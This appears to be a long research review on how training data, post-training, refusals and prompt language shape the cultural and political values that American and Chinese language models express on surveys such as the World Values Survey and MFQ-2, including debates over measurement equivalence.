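|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.7% | 16.2% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 3.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 22.8% | 3.8% |
| Common Crawl (web archive) | 43.0% | 4.1% | 52.9% |

By these estimates, Chinese made up a several times larger share of Qwen's training data than of Llama's or Gemma's, but most of Qwen's data was still English. Takase and Honda checked the method on Llama 2, where the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80). The exact percentages are still uncertain, because a ranking can be correct even when the percentages are wrong, and because the estimates come from small versions of each model.

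### Why comparing families cannot isolate the corpus

Many studies infer the effect of training text by comparing model families. Xu and colleagues chose Llama and Mistral, which were trained mainly on English, and two Qwen models with stronger Chinese, partly to study the effect of training data composition. A gap between Qwen and Llama could reflect Chinese training text, but the two families also differ in how their developers filtered web data, who wrote the tuning examples, what the models were trained to refuse, and perhaps which other models' outputs they were trained on.

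Adding more model families does not solve this, because the differences tend to occur together. Chinese developers generally train on more Chinese text, hire more Chinese-speaking staff, and have to meet Chinese rules. A study of fifty families could find a strong correlation between the share of Chinese text and some value score, even if the staff who tuned the models caused the whole correlation.

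Comparing models built on the same base model removes many of these differences. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) reports that Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama with more Chinese in its training, performed better in Chinese cultural contexts. That is better evidence of a training effect than a gap between Llama and Qwen. But adding Chinese text changes both the language and the content of the training data, so the improvement could come from reading Chinese better or from learning more about China.

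### Base models and tuned models

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained. It shares the same pretraining text as its tuned version, so any difference between the two comes from post-training. Negru and colleagues guessed that post-training caused the national differences in their debate study, and *It's the humans, not the data* tested a similar idea on seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

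The test describes a clash between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft. It includes one question about which country acted more justifiably and another about which acted less justifiably, each with the countries in both orders. The score is the log-odds of siding with China. In English, the base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, roughly equivalent to siding with China 46% of the time, and the tuned version scored +2.91, roughly equivalent to 95%. Tuning moved six of the seven models in the direction expected from the developer's country. The exception was Yi, a Chinese model that moved slightly away from China.

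*It's the humans, not the data* concludes that the bias originates in post-training. This is well supported for Qwen's English answers, although the effect was smaller (+0.84) when the model wrote out its reasons before choosing. The wider claim is less certain because, as the study acknowledges, a base model can have a preference that this format does not reveal. The study also describes Qwen's pretraining text as mainly Chinese, and treats the neutral base model as evidence that Chinese text does not make a model favour China. That evidence is weaker if only about 16% of the text was Chinese, as Takase and Honda estimate.

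All seven base models leaned further towards China in Chinese than in English, by an average of 0.32. The tuned models' average shift was 0.52, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.66). Post-training changed how the models answered in English, but there is no good evidence that it systematically changed how much their answers shifted between languages.

Pretraining could have caused the shift in the base models, but so could the wording of the Chinese scenarios, which Claude translated. The result for Mistral's base model means little, because the model gave almost no probability to either answer in English.

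Post-training has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference optimization then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances of small Llama 3 models on topics such as abortion. Fine-tuning set the stances, and preference optimization on two popular public datasets hardly changed them. A researcher who can get only one set of post-training data should probably ask for the fine-tuning examples.

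### Safety training and cultural knowledge

Refusals change differently during training. Zahraei and colleagues put 864 survey questions to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. Twenty-nine of the questions were about subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of these questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones.

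The developer of OLMo-3 publishes the model from each stage of training. The 32-billion-parameter version refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after preference optimization and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give became no less accurate. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the survey average, they scored 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667 at the three stages.

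When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues also looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the answer options. These matched the survey averages slightly better (0.718) than the answers models gave when they didn't refuse (0.690). Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training often blocks cultural knowledge without erasing it, an effect they call the alignment veto. They could also turn refusals on and off by changing the model's internal activity, which supports the idea that refusal is separate from cultural knowledge.

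The accuracy gap is weaker evidence for a veto than the refusal experiment is, because the refused questions differ from the answered ones and their survey averages may be easier to match. Reversing or relabelling the options also changed the readings for single questions, so only averages across questions are informative.

A model may refuse an item in one language and answer it in another while assigning similar probabilities to the options in both. The direction of such differences is hard to predict. When models played a citizen of the country, for example, they refused less in the local language than in English. Models designed for a region do not necessarily refuse less either. ALLaM-7B, which specialises in Arabic, had the largest refusal gap between sensitive and harmless questions, at 37.6 points.

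Answers in Arabic, Persian or Turkish matched the survey averages less well than answers in English, by 0.050 on average. Zahraei and colleagues do not attribute this drop to culture, because most of the models have weaker general ability in those languages.

### Tuning in one language and testing in five

An experiment can show whether English tuning data affect answers in other languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of two small models, Phi3.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B. They used statements from English-language party manifestos, with 20,000 examples for each side. Each example paired a statement with an agreeing and a disagreeing reply, and training made the politically preferred reply more likely. The preferred reply agreed with the statement in half of each set, so the models could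 not succeed just by agreeing more often.

Weeber and colleagues then tested the models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, using the same voting-advice statements that had shown few differences between languages before tuning. The models' answers shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages, even though all the training examples were in English. Shifts to the right were larger than shifts to the left, probably because both models had started on the left. Significant differences between languages remained on only one subject, the welfare state, and only in the right-leaning version of Llama.

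These results suggest that tuning a model on English data also changes its opinions in other languages. If tuning carries over this well, it changes the model's scores across languages and adds little to its language shift. That fits the comparison of base and tuned models, where tuning changed English scores a lot but had no clear effect on the shift.

The experiment did not include Chinese, and the carry-over may be weaker between languages that share less vocabulary and use different scripts. It also did not identify a mechanism. English may have a special role because models train on so much English text, in which case tuning in Italian would affect English less. Weeber and colleagues cite a study in which Choenni and colleagues tuned models in Persian, Korean, Hindi and Russian. Choenni and colleagues found that the choice of tuning language had little effect, but also that cultural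 values changed differently across twelve test languages.

Weeber and colleagues shifted opinions with the same kind of preference training that hardly changed them in *Value Drifts*. The difference probably comes from the training data. Every pair in the manifesto data contrasted left with right, while general-purpose preference data may seldom reward one political stance over another.

### Adding Chinese text to one model

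The clearest test of pretraining content is in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. The researchers started with Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, with similar topics and dates
- a random sample of other Chinese web text.

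Every version then received the same kind of English post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's Chinese answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. All three sets were in Chinese, so practice in the language cannot explain why the scripted articles had the largest effect. The matched news articles make it unlikely that the topics alone explain it either.

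The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it was also large in Japanese, smaller in Korean, and present in English. The researchers attribute this pattern to shared tokens, since Japanese uses many of the same characters as Chinese. Content in one language can therefore produce a language shift, because its effect weakens as it spreads to other languages. In the experiment by Weeber and colleagues, by contrast, English tuning had a nearly uniform effect across languages. The stage of training, the choice of languages, or the dominance of English could each explain the difference.

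The experiment shows that state-scripted text can produce such a shift. It does not show how much of the shift in a commercial model comes from such text, because training a finished model further on these articles differs from mixing them into trillions of other tokens. The experiment also measured attitudes to a government, so its results are a poor guide to attitudes on less tightly controlled subjects, such as working hours.

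Commercial models show the pattern this explanation predicts. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes an audit of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power, compared with answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries with less free media differ in many other ways.

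Continued pretraining can also improve a model's knowledge and comprehension, which could change its survey answers. Takase and Honda compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Swallow, a version trained on another 210 billion tokens of Japanese. Swallow scored 58.3 on one test of Japanese culture, compared with 30.7 for Llama, and 60.0 on mathematics problems in Japanese, compared with 53.2. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained on 18 billion extra Japanese tokens showed no clear gain in cultural knowledge. A change in value scores after such training may therefore partly reflect better understanding of the items, which is why the comparison between different Chinese texts is useful.

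### Matching answers to training documents

Researchers can also search the training data for text that resembles a model's answers. This is possible for OLMo-2-32B because its developer has published its training data. Farid and colleagues used the OLMoTrace tool to find phrases from the model's moral reasoning that appear word for word in that data. They traced 26,382 English responses, 6,072 Chinese responses to dilemmas of Chinese origin, and 970 responses to a smaller set of dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

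About 3.1% of the tokens in the English responses were part of a matching passage, and the shares in other languages were similarly low. Correct and incorrect judgements had nearly the same overlap, so the model was not simply copying the right answers. More than 90% of the documents matched to English responses came from one large web collection, compared with about 51% for Chinese and 18% for Russian. Among matched documents with a web address, 97% of those for English responses and 89% of those for Chinese responses were in the same language as the response.

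That last result is weak evidence that the model draws on Chinese sources when it reasons in Chinese, because a search for an exact Chinese phrase will nearly always find Chinese documents. If the model had learned a moral principle from English books and expressed it in Chinese, the search would still return Chinese pages that happened to use the same words.

Matching can also miss the documents that most influenced an answer, because a model may learn a view from thousands of texts that share no long phrase with that answer. A common phrase may match many documents that had no influence. Farid and colleagues state that the matches do not establish that any document caused a judgement. OLMo-2 is also mainly an English model, so its Chinese matches may be a poor guide to Qwen's.

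Evidence that a model has seen certain text does not by itself show that the text changed the model's answers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of the distinctive phrases from such media. These findings show that the text was available and the models had probably learned some of it. The claim that it changed their answers depends on the experiment with Llama 2.

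### A stronger test

A stronger test would start with one base model and change only the language or only the content of the extra training text. Suppose the question is whether Chinese text makes a model favour duty to ageing parents. The researcher prepares essays that favour this duty and neutral essays of the same length and style, each in English and in Chinese. Bilingual writers check that the two language versions make the same points. Four copies of the model each receive one set of essays, followed by identical post-training, and then answer the same items in both languages. The results might look like this, as changes from the original model on a 5-point scale:

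| Extra training text | English answers | Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, in English | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Favours duty, in English | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Neutral, in Chinese | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Favours duty, in Chinese | +0.1 | +0.5 |

In this invented case, the neutral Chinese essays raise the Chinese answers by 0.1, perhaps because the model understands the items better. Subtracting this leaves the Chinese essays that favour duty with an effect of 0.4 on the Chinese answers, compared with 0.1 on the English answers, so they create a language shift of 0.3 points. The same arguments in English raise the answers in both languages almost equally, changing the shift by only 0.1 points in the opposite direction.

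No study described here has crossed language and content in this way. The Llama 2 experiment varied the content of Chinese training text and tested in several languages, while Weeber and colleagues varied the content of English training text and tested in five languages. Neither trained models on the same content in two languages.

The test needs more controls. Each copy should be trained several times, with the documents in a different random order each time, because results could differ between runs by chance. None of the survey items should repeat sentences from the essays. Training on several amounts of extra text would show whether the effect grows steadily or levels off. Repeating the test on a second base model with more Chinese in its pretraining, such as Qwen, would show whether the result depends on how proficient the model already was in Chinese.

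Even a clear result would show only that a route can produce a shift. To find out whether it produced the shift in a released model, someone would have to retrain that model without the suspected text, which in practice only its developer can do. Outside researchers can partly answer the question for models such as OLMo-3 by giving the same items, in every language, to the published version from each training stage. A shift already present in the base model did not originate in post-training. If the shift first appears after preference optimization, the likely cause is the preference data or the refusals learned at that stage.

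## Decide whether what remains is a cultural difference

Some gaps between American and Chinese models will remain after a researcher has varied the wording, dealt with refusals and looked for odd items. Calling such a gap cultural implies that the models differ in the same way as people in the two countries. But a stable gap can have a more mundane cause, since one developer may train its models to give more moderate ratings than another does.

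### What the claim requires

To write that two groups of models differ in cultural values, a researcher would need to show that the gap:

- appears both when all the models answer in English and when they all answer in Chinese
- survives new translations and new item formats, such as forced choices instead of ratings
- appears on items written first in Chinese as well as on items written first in English
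- runs in the same direction, and on the same items, as the gap between people in the two countries
- shows in what the models do outside the questionnaire, for example in the advice they give.

Few would dispute that the gap between models must appear within each language, because otherwise the language alone could explain it. The other requirements are more open to dispute. Leading users of the World Values Survey reject strict tests of whether translated items are equivalent. Hu and colleagues, who proposed that models have a machine culture of their own, would not expect models to follow a human pattern at all. Their view is a fair reason to study models on their own terms, but a gap with no human counterpart should not be called American or Chinese culture.

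In the two tests described earlier, Song and colleagues and Contreras found only weak links between models' questionnaire answers and their other replies. This is why a claim about models' values needs evidence from behaviour, even though researchers routinely describe people's values from surveys alone. A researcher who claims only that the models state different values does not need this evidence.

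### Twenty models and two populations

The study by Haslett and colleagues is the most directly relevant to the human pattern. Its American models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Its Chinese models were Baichuan2-13B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4-Plus, Kimi 1.5, Kimi K2, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B and Yi-34B. Each model answered in English and Chinese, and with a Chinese persona, an American persona or no persona.

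The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the MFQ-2, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people on the 19 World Values Survey items. They standardised each respondent's answers to an average of zero, so that a habit of giving high ratings would not affect the comparison, then used cosine similarity to measure how closely each model's pattern of answers matched each person's. On standardised answers, cosine similarity equals an ordinary correlation. It compares priorities, such as whether someone rates care above loyalty, and is unaffected by any language shift that adds the same amount to every item.

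The main comparison used no persona. It measured the models' Chinese answers against those of Chinese people and their English answers against those of Americans. Models from both countries answered the same text in each language, so a poor translation could create a difference by country of origin only if it affected the two groups of models differently.

On the World Values Survey items, the models' similarity to Chinese people was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This skew was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models (roughly 0.285) than for the American ones (roughly 0.315). On the MFQ-2, the skew was 0.175, and the models' origin made no detectable difference (p > 0.7).

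Even the 0.03 is fragile. The regression treated some 77,000 pairings of a person with a model as separate observations, which makes almost any difference statistically significant. It included only eight Chinese and seven American models because the other five refused to answer at least one item on all 20 tries. Dropping a single item, on whether homosexuality is justifiable, changed the skew by 0.028.

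A second analysis included the personas and measured how much similarity rose when the language, the persona or the model's origin matched the people's country.

| Increase in similarity from matching | MFQ-2 | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Persona | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Origin | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Haslett and colleagues conclude that language and persona only slightly reduce the American skew, but the language effect is larger than their coefficients suggest. Switching a model to Chinese tends to make its answers more like Chinese people's and less like Americans', so the gap between the two similarities narrows by about twice the coefficient. On the World Values Survey items, it narrows by 0.08, more than a quarter of the skew. Language did not reverse the skew, but its effect was about five times as large as that of the model's origin.

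A few items accounted for much of the skew. Without the six care items, the MFQ-2 skew would shrink by about a third. Models and Americans rated care above every other foundation, while Chinese people gave it only average ratings. On the World Values Survey, the items that contributed most were homosexuality and casual sex, which Chinese people found less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them, which Chinese people found more justifiable. The Chinese models, however, rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did, the reverse of the human gap.

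On the MFQ-2, the average profile of Chinese respondents was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This can happen if Americans' answers cluster more tightly around a pattern that both countries partly share. Even a model that perfectly reproduced the average Chinese profile would then have seemed slightly American. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that each of the 20 models was skewed toward Americans far more than the average Chinese profile was.

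### Two studies that seem to disagree

Matching the language looks much more effective in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025). They put 144 World Values Survey questions, in the official translations, to eight models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3 70B, Aya-23-35B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For ten countries, they compared English prompts with prompts in the national language, without a persona, with a persona, and with a persona plus examples of real survey results from that country. The national language raised agreement with the country's people in over 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and persona condition.

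A model in this study did not give its own view. It wrote out the percentage of people who would choose each option, following an instruction to rely on its "understanding of how humans may respond". The score for agreement with a country is:

agreement = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to make the model's percentages match the country's. The researchers then average the scores across all questions.

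Without a persona, the eight models' average agreement with China rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. On a question with four options, that gain is about 0.07 of the distance between adjacent options. Agreement rose for every model, but the rise was statistically significant for only three. The 82% figure is the share of cases in which agreement rose, regardless of the size of the increase.

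A rise in agreement with China also doesn't show that the models became more Chinese than American. The published comparison gives agreement only with the target country, and a model that spread its percentages more evenly could move closer to many countries at once. In English, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for agreement with the United States and 0.817 for agreement with China. Switching to Chinese raised the score for China to 0.850, which is still below the English-language score for the United States.

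The same table gives little evidence that a model's country of origin matters. In English, the three Chinese models averaged 0.813 for agreement with China and the four American ones 0.814. In Chinese, the averages were 0.847 for the Chinese models and 0.835 for the American ones, but the American average rises to 0.848 without GPT-3.5, the oldest model.

Luther and Brown used a third approach in their study of DeepSeek and GPT models. They changed "you" to "the average person" in Hofstede's 24-question survey so that the models would answer. They collected 20 complete sets of answers per condition at a temperature of 2, a very high setting, to imitate the variety of a population. They counted a model's answers as strongly aligned with a country if the scores on the six dimensions differed from the country's by a total of 90 points or less, an average of 15 or less per dimension.

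Without a persona, four of the six models were strongly aligned with the United States in English, at distances of 68.5 points for DeepSeek-V3, 76.25 for its successor V3.1, 76.75 for GPT-5 and 86.5 for GPT-4o. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in every combination of language and persona. GPT-4, an American model, was closer to China in English, at 127.75 points from China and 191.75 from the United States. Switching from English to Chinese cut the six models' average distance from China from 225 points to 191, but in Chinese they were still only 145 points from the United States.

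Those distances depend on a delicate calculation. The individualism score, for instance, is:

individualism = 35 × (Q4 − Q1) + 35 × (Q9 − Q6) + constant

Each Q is the average answer to that question. If a translation shifts one of these averages by half a point, the dimension score moves by 17.5 points, more than the average allowed for strong alignment. The researchers also chose the constants to fit the models' scores into a range from 0 to 100. Different constants would raise or lower all the models' scores together and could change which country a model is closest to.

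| Study | What the model was asked for | Effect of switching from English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Haslett and colleagues | Its own view | Similarity gap narrows by about 0.08, models still closer to Americans |
| Liu and colleagues | Percentages of people choosing each option | Agreement with China rises from 0.812 to 0.837 |
| Luther and Brown | The average person's answers | Distance from China falls from 225 to 191, models still closer to the United States |

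The disagreement is therefore mostly about emphasis. All three studies found that Chinese prompts moved the models' answers somewhat closer to those of Chinese people, and the two that report the comparison found that the answers were still closer to those of Americans. Differences in the items affect the size of this skew. The 19 ethical items focus heavily on sex, family and life-and-death choices, on which Chinese and American people differ widely, while the 144 questions cover a much wider range of subjects.

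The answer format also matters. A model asked to predict what "humans" think may treat a Chinese prompt as a sign that the humans are Chinese. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese prompts raised agreement by the same 0.024 when a persona had already named the country. The models may also have memorized the survey. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* warns that current models were probably trained on the World Values Survey's questions and published results.

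That study used the European Social Survey instead and tested newer models, but only in English, and compared them only with people in Europe and Israel. On the questions that all ten models answered, average agreement with respondents was 0.58 for GPT-5.5, 0.61 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, scored much closer to GPT-5.5 than Claude Opus 4.7 did, although the other two are both American. *GYROval* likewise found no link between where a developer is located and how much a model's answers shift with language.

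### What the human answers measure

All these comparisons use the gap between Chinese and American people's answers as the cultural difference that models should reproduce. But people in China answered the World Values Survey in Chinese and people in the United States answered it in English, so the human gap includes the same language and wording effects that researchers try to remove from the models' scores.

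Official translations can make a translation effect look like a cultural difference. Suppose a Chinese item uses 上帝 for "God", and both people and models give low ratings because they take it to mean the Protestant God. Switching a model from the English item to the Chinese one would then raise its agreement with Chinese people. The language would seem to have brought out Chinese values, even though the model and the people had only answered the same narrower question.

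Studies of bilingual people can estimate how language affects human answers, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. In *Ethnic Affirmation Versus Cross-Cultural Accommodation* (1982), Michael Bond and Kuo-Shu Yang studied Chinese bilinguals in Hong Kong. Sometimes people's answers were more Western when they answered in English, which Bond and Yang call accommodation. At other times their answers were more Chinese, as if the foreign language had prompted them to affirm their identity. No single correction could remove both effects from the human gap.

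Using a second language can also change people's moral choices for reasons that have little to do with culture. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Costa and colleagues in which people made more utilitarian decisions in a foreign language than in their own. The usual explanation is that a foreign language evokes less emotion. A model has no native language in that sense, so a similar shift in its answers might have a different cause.

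Singapore might offer a better comparison, because its World Values Survey questionnaire exists in Chinese, English and Malay. Comparing respondents who used different versions would hold the country constant, but people who choose English may differ from those who choose Chinese in ways other than language. Liu and colleagues left out countries with several questionnaire languages because such a country's results may not represent the speakers of any one language.

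### The dispute over survey comparisons

Survey researchers also disagree about whether the World Values Survey's scales can compare countries as different as China and the United States. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), Alemán and Woods would limit comparisons on these scales to a few advanced post-industrial democracies. If they are right, a model's position between the American and Chinese averages has no clear meaning.

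*Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015), by Welzel and the survey's founder, Ronald Inglehart, rejects this kind of test. They argue that an index such as emancipative values is valid if countries' average scores relate to things outside the index in the way theory predicts, even if its items don't correlate among individuals.

*Non-Invariance?* (2021) offers an arithmetical explanation for failed invariance tests. Suppose answers about divorce and homosexuality range from 1 to 10 in one country, while in another almost everyone answers 1 to both. Answers in the second country hardly vary, so the correlation between the two items may be weak there. The two countries would then fail an invariance test even if everyone had understood the questions in the same way.

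*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023) raises three objections to the position of Welzel's group. First, the group treats a value index as the sum of its parts, much as a cost-of-living index adds up prices, but gives too little reason to abandon the usual view that an underlying value causes the answers. Second, statistical methods for ordered answer categories can handle averages near the end of a scale. Third, checking whether an index predicts other things across countries already assumes that its scores are comparable.

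The third objection is the strongest, because a biased score can still correlate with the variables it should. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* supports this objection with simulations and data from the World Values Survey's index of personal choice. It also agrees that narrow use of the standard test can mislead. Welzel's group replied in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that unequal averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. A failed test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people understood the items differently, though the proof doesn't show that they understood them alike.

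In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) also supports testing for invariance. However, when Rudnev and Hermann Dülmer tried such a test, they found so much non-invariance that their statistical models would not converge.

Welzel's argument that an index can be validated by its links to outside measures sets a demanding standard for AI models. A country's scores can be compared with its laws, institutions and birth rates, but a model's scores can be compared only with its behaviour. Anyone who uses this argument to skip the invariance tests would therefore need good evidence that a model's answers predict what it does elsewhere, and the existing evidence is weak.

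A national average also hides large differences among people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites Fischer and Schwartz, who found that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and others, who defend the nation as a powerful cultural unit. Its own results partly support both sides. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement with models as 15 social and demographic characteristics together. Models also agreed more with richer and better-educated people. A model that looks American on a survey may therefore partly resemble university graduates. Comparing it with Chinese graduates alone would help test this.

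### Items written first in Chinese and other languages

A questionnaire written in English can cover only differences its authors thought of. Xu and colleagues started from Chinese instead. They took topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write dilemmas in Chinese about the twelve values the government promotes as core socialist values. Two trained graduate students reviewed all 19,200 dilemmas and kept the 14,400 that both approved. These were then translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, and other students checked the translations.

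Models rated how strongly they agreed with the action that upheld the Chinese value. The table gives average ratings over the twelve values in four of the languages.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

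In Chinese, the two Qwen models scored only 1.5 points above Llama, and in Russian the French model, Mistral, scored highest. If Chinese models held these values more strongly, Qwen should have scored clearly higher on these items. Qwen did support freedom less strongly than Llama, as is commonly expected of Chinese models, but freedom is only one of the twelve values.

The dilemmas may be too easy to reveal cultural differences. The alternative to the approved action puts short-term or personal gain ahead of a value such as integrity, friendliness or the rule of law. People in most countries would approve of the same choice, so a high score is weak evidence about Chinese culture. A better item would set two respectable values against each other, such as frankness with a parent and respect for that parent's judgement.

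The results also depend on the response format. When Qwen3-8B rated its agreement, it scored 4.7 points higher in English than in Chinese, but when it had to choose between the two actions, its probability of choosing the approved one was nearly the same in both languages (62.7% in English and 62.6% in Chinese). A researcher with only the ratings would have reported a language shift that did not appear in the choices.

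*CIVICS*, an older dataset by Pistilli and colleagues, avoids both machine-written items and a single source language. It contains 699 statements in German, Italian, French, English and Turkish, taken from governments, political parties, campaign groups and news agencies. People with native or near-native command of each language chose the statements, which cover immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. The dataset has nothing in Chinese, and the models tested are now several generations old, so it is now useful mainly as an example of method.

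Five chat models (Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, Command-R, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Gemma-1.1-7b-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) responded to the statements in their original language and in English translation. They refused 29 times on the original German statements and 77 times on the English translations. For the Italian statements, they refused 23 times in the original and 52 times in translation. Either the translation or the switch to English could be responsible, because the two happened together. Qwen accounted for 257 of the 351 refusals, and its most common stated reason was a lack of access to real-time information, so the refusals are weak evidence about Chinese attitudes to European immigration.

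Survey items taken from real political debate are hard to use in another country. One German statement concerns the legal privileges of Turkish citizens in Germany, and a faithful Chinese translation would be a question about foreign politics. Local items are therefore better for comparing models within one language than for comparing languages.

In a balanced questionnaire, one team writes half the items in Chinese, another writes half in English, and each half is translated into the other language. If Chinese models score higher on family duty in both halves and both languages, the result does not depend on where the items came from. If the gap appears only on the items first written in Chinese, the researcher should look at what those items cover that the English ones do not.

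### One claim against the requirements

*Evaluating Moral Beliefs Across LLMs Through a Pluralistic Framework*, a 2024 study by Xuelin Liu and others, compared GPT-3.5 and Gemini with ChatGLM-2 and Ernie. According to Haslett and colleagues, it found that the American models express individualist values and the Chinese models collectivist ones. With two models per country, only a very large gap would count as evidence about the effect of origin.

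Later results within each language do not fit the general claim. Luther and Brown found that DeepSeek-V3 without a persona gave highly individualist answers in both English and Chinese. Changing the format can even reverse the expected order, as it did for GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 on the pairing task Hu and colleagues used.

The human comparison is the weakest part of the 2024 study. It used a single sample of 30 Chinese university students as a stand-in for people with Western values, on the grounds that they were young and educated. With no American participants, it could not show that the gap between the models matched the gap between the two populations. Haslett and colleagues compared models with thousands of people from both countries and found that Chinese and American models both answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

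Whether models from different regions behave differently is still an open question. Jeripity Venkata's audit of personal advice scored replies on this same scale, from collectivist to individualist, but all three models giving advice were American. Repeating the audit with several Chinese models, in both languages, would test this directly.

The 2024 measurements could still be correct, because ChatGLM-2 may well have answered differently from DeepSeek-V3. They support the claim that ChatGLM-2 and Ernie gave more collectivist answers than GPT-3.5 and Gemini on one set of items, but not the claim that Chinese models are collectivist because they come from China.
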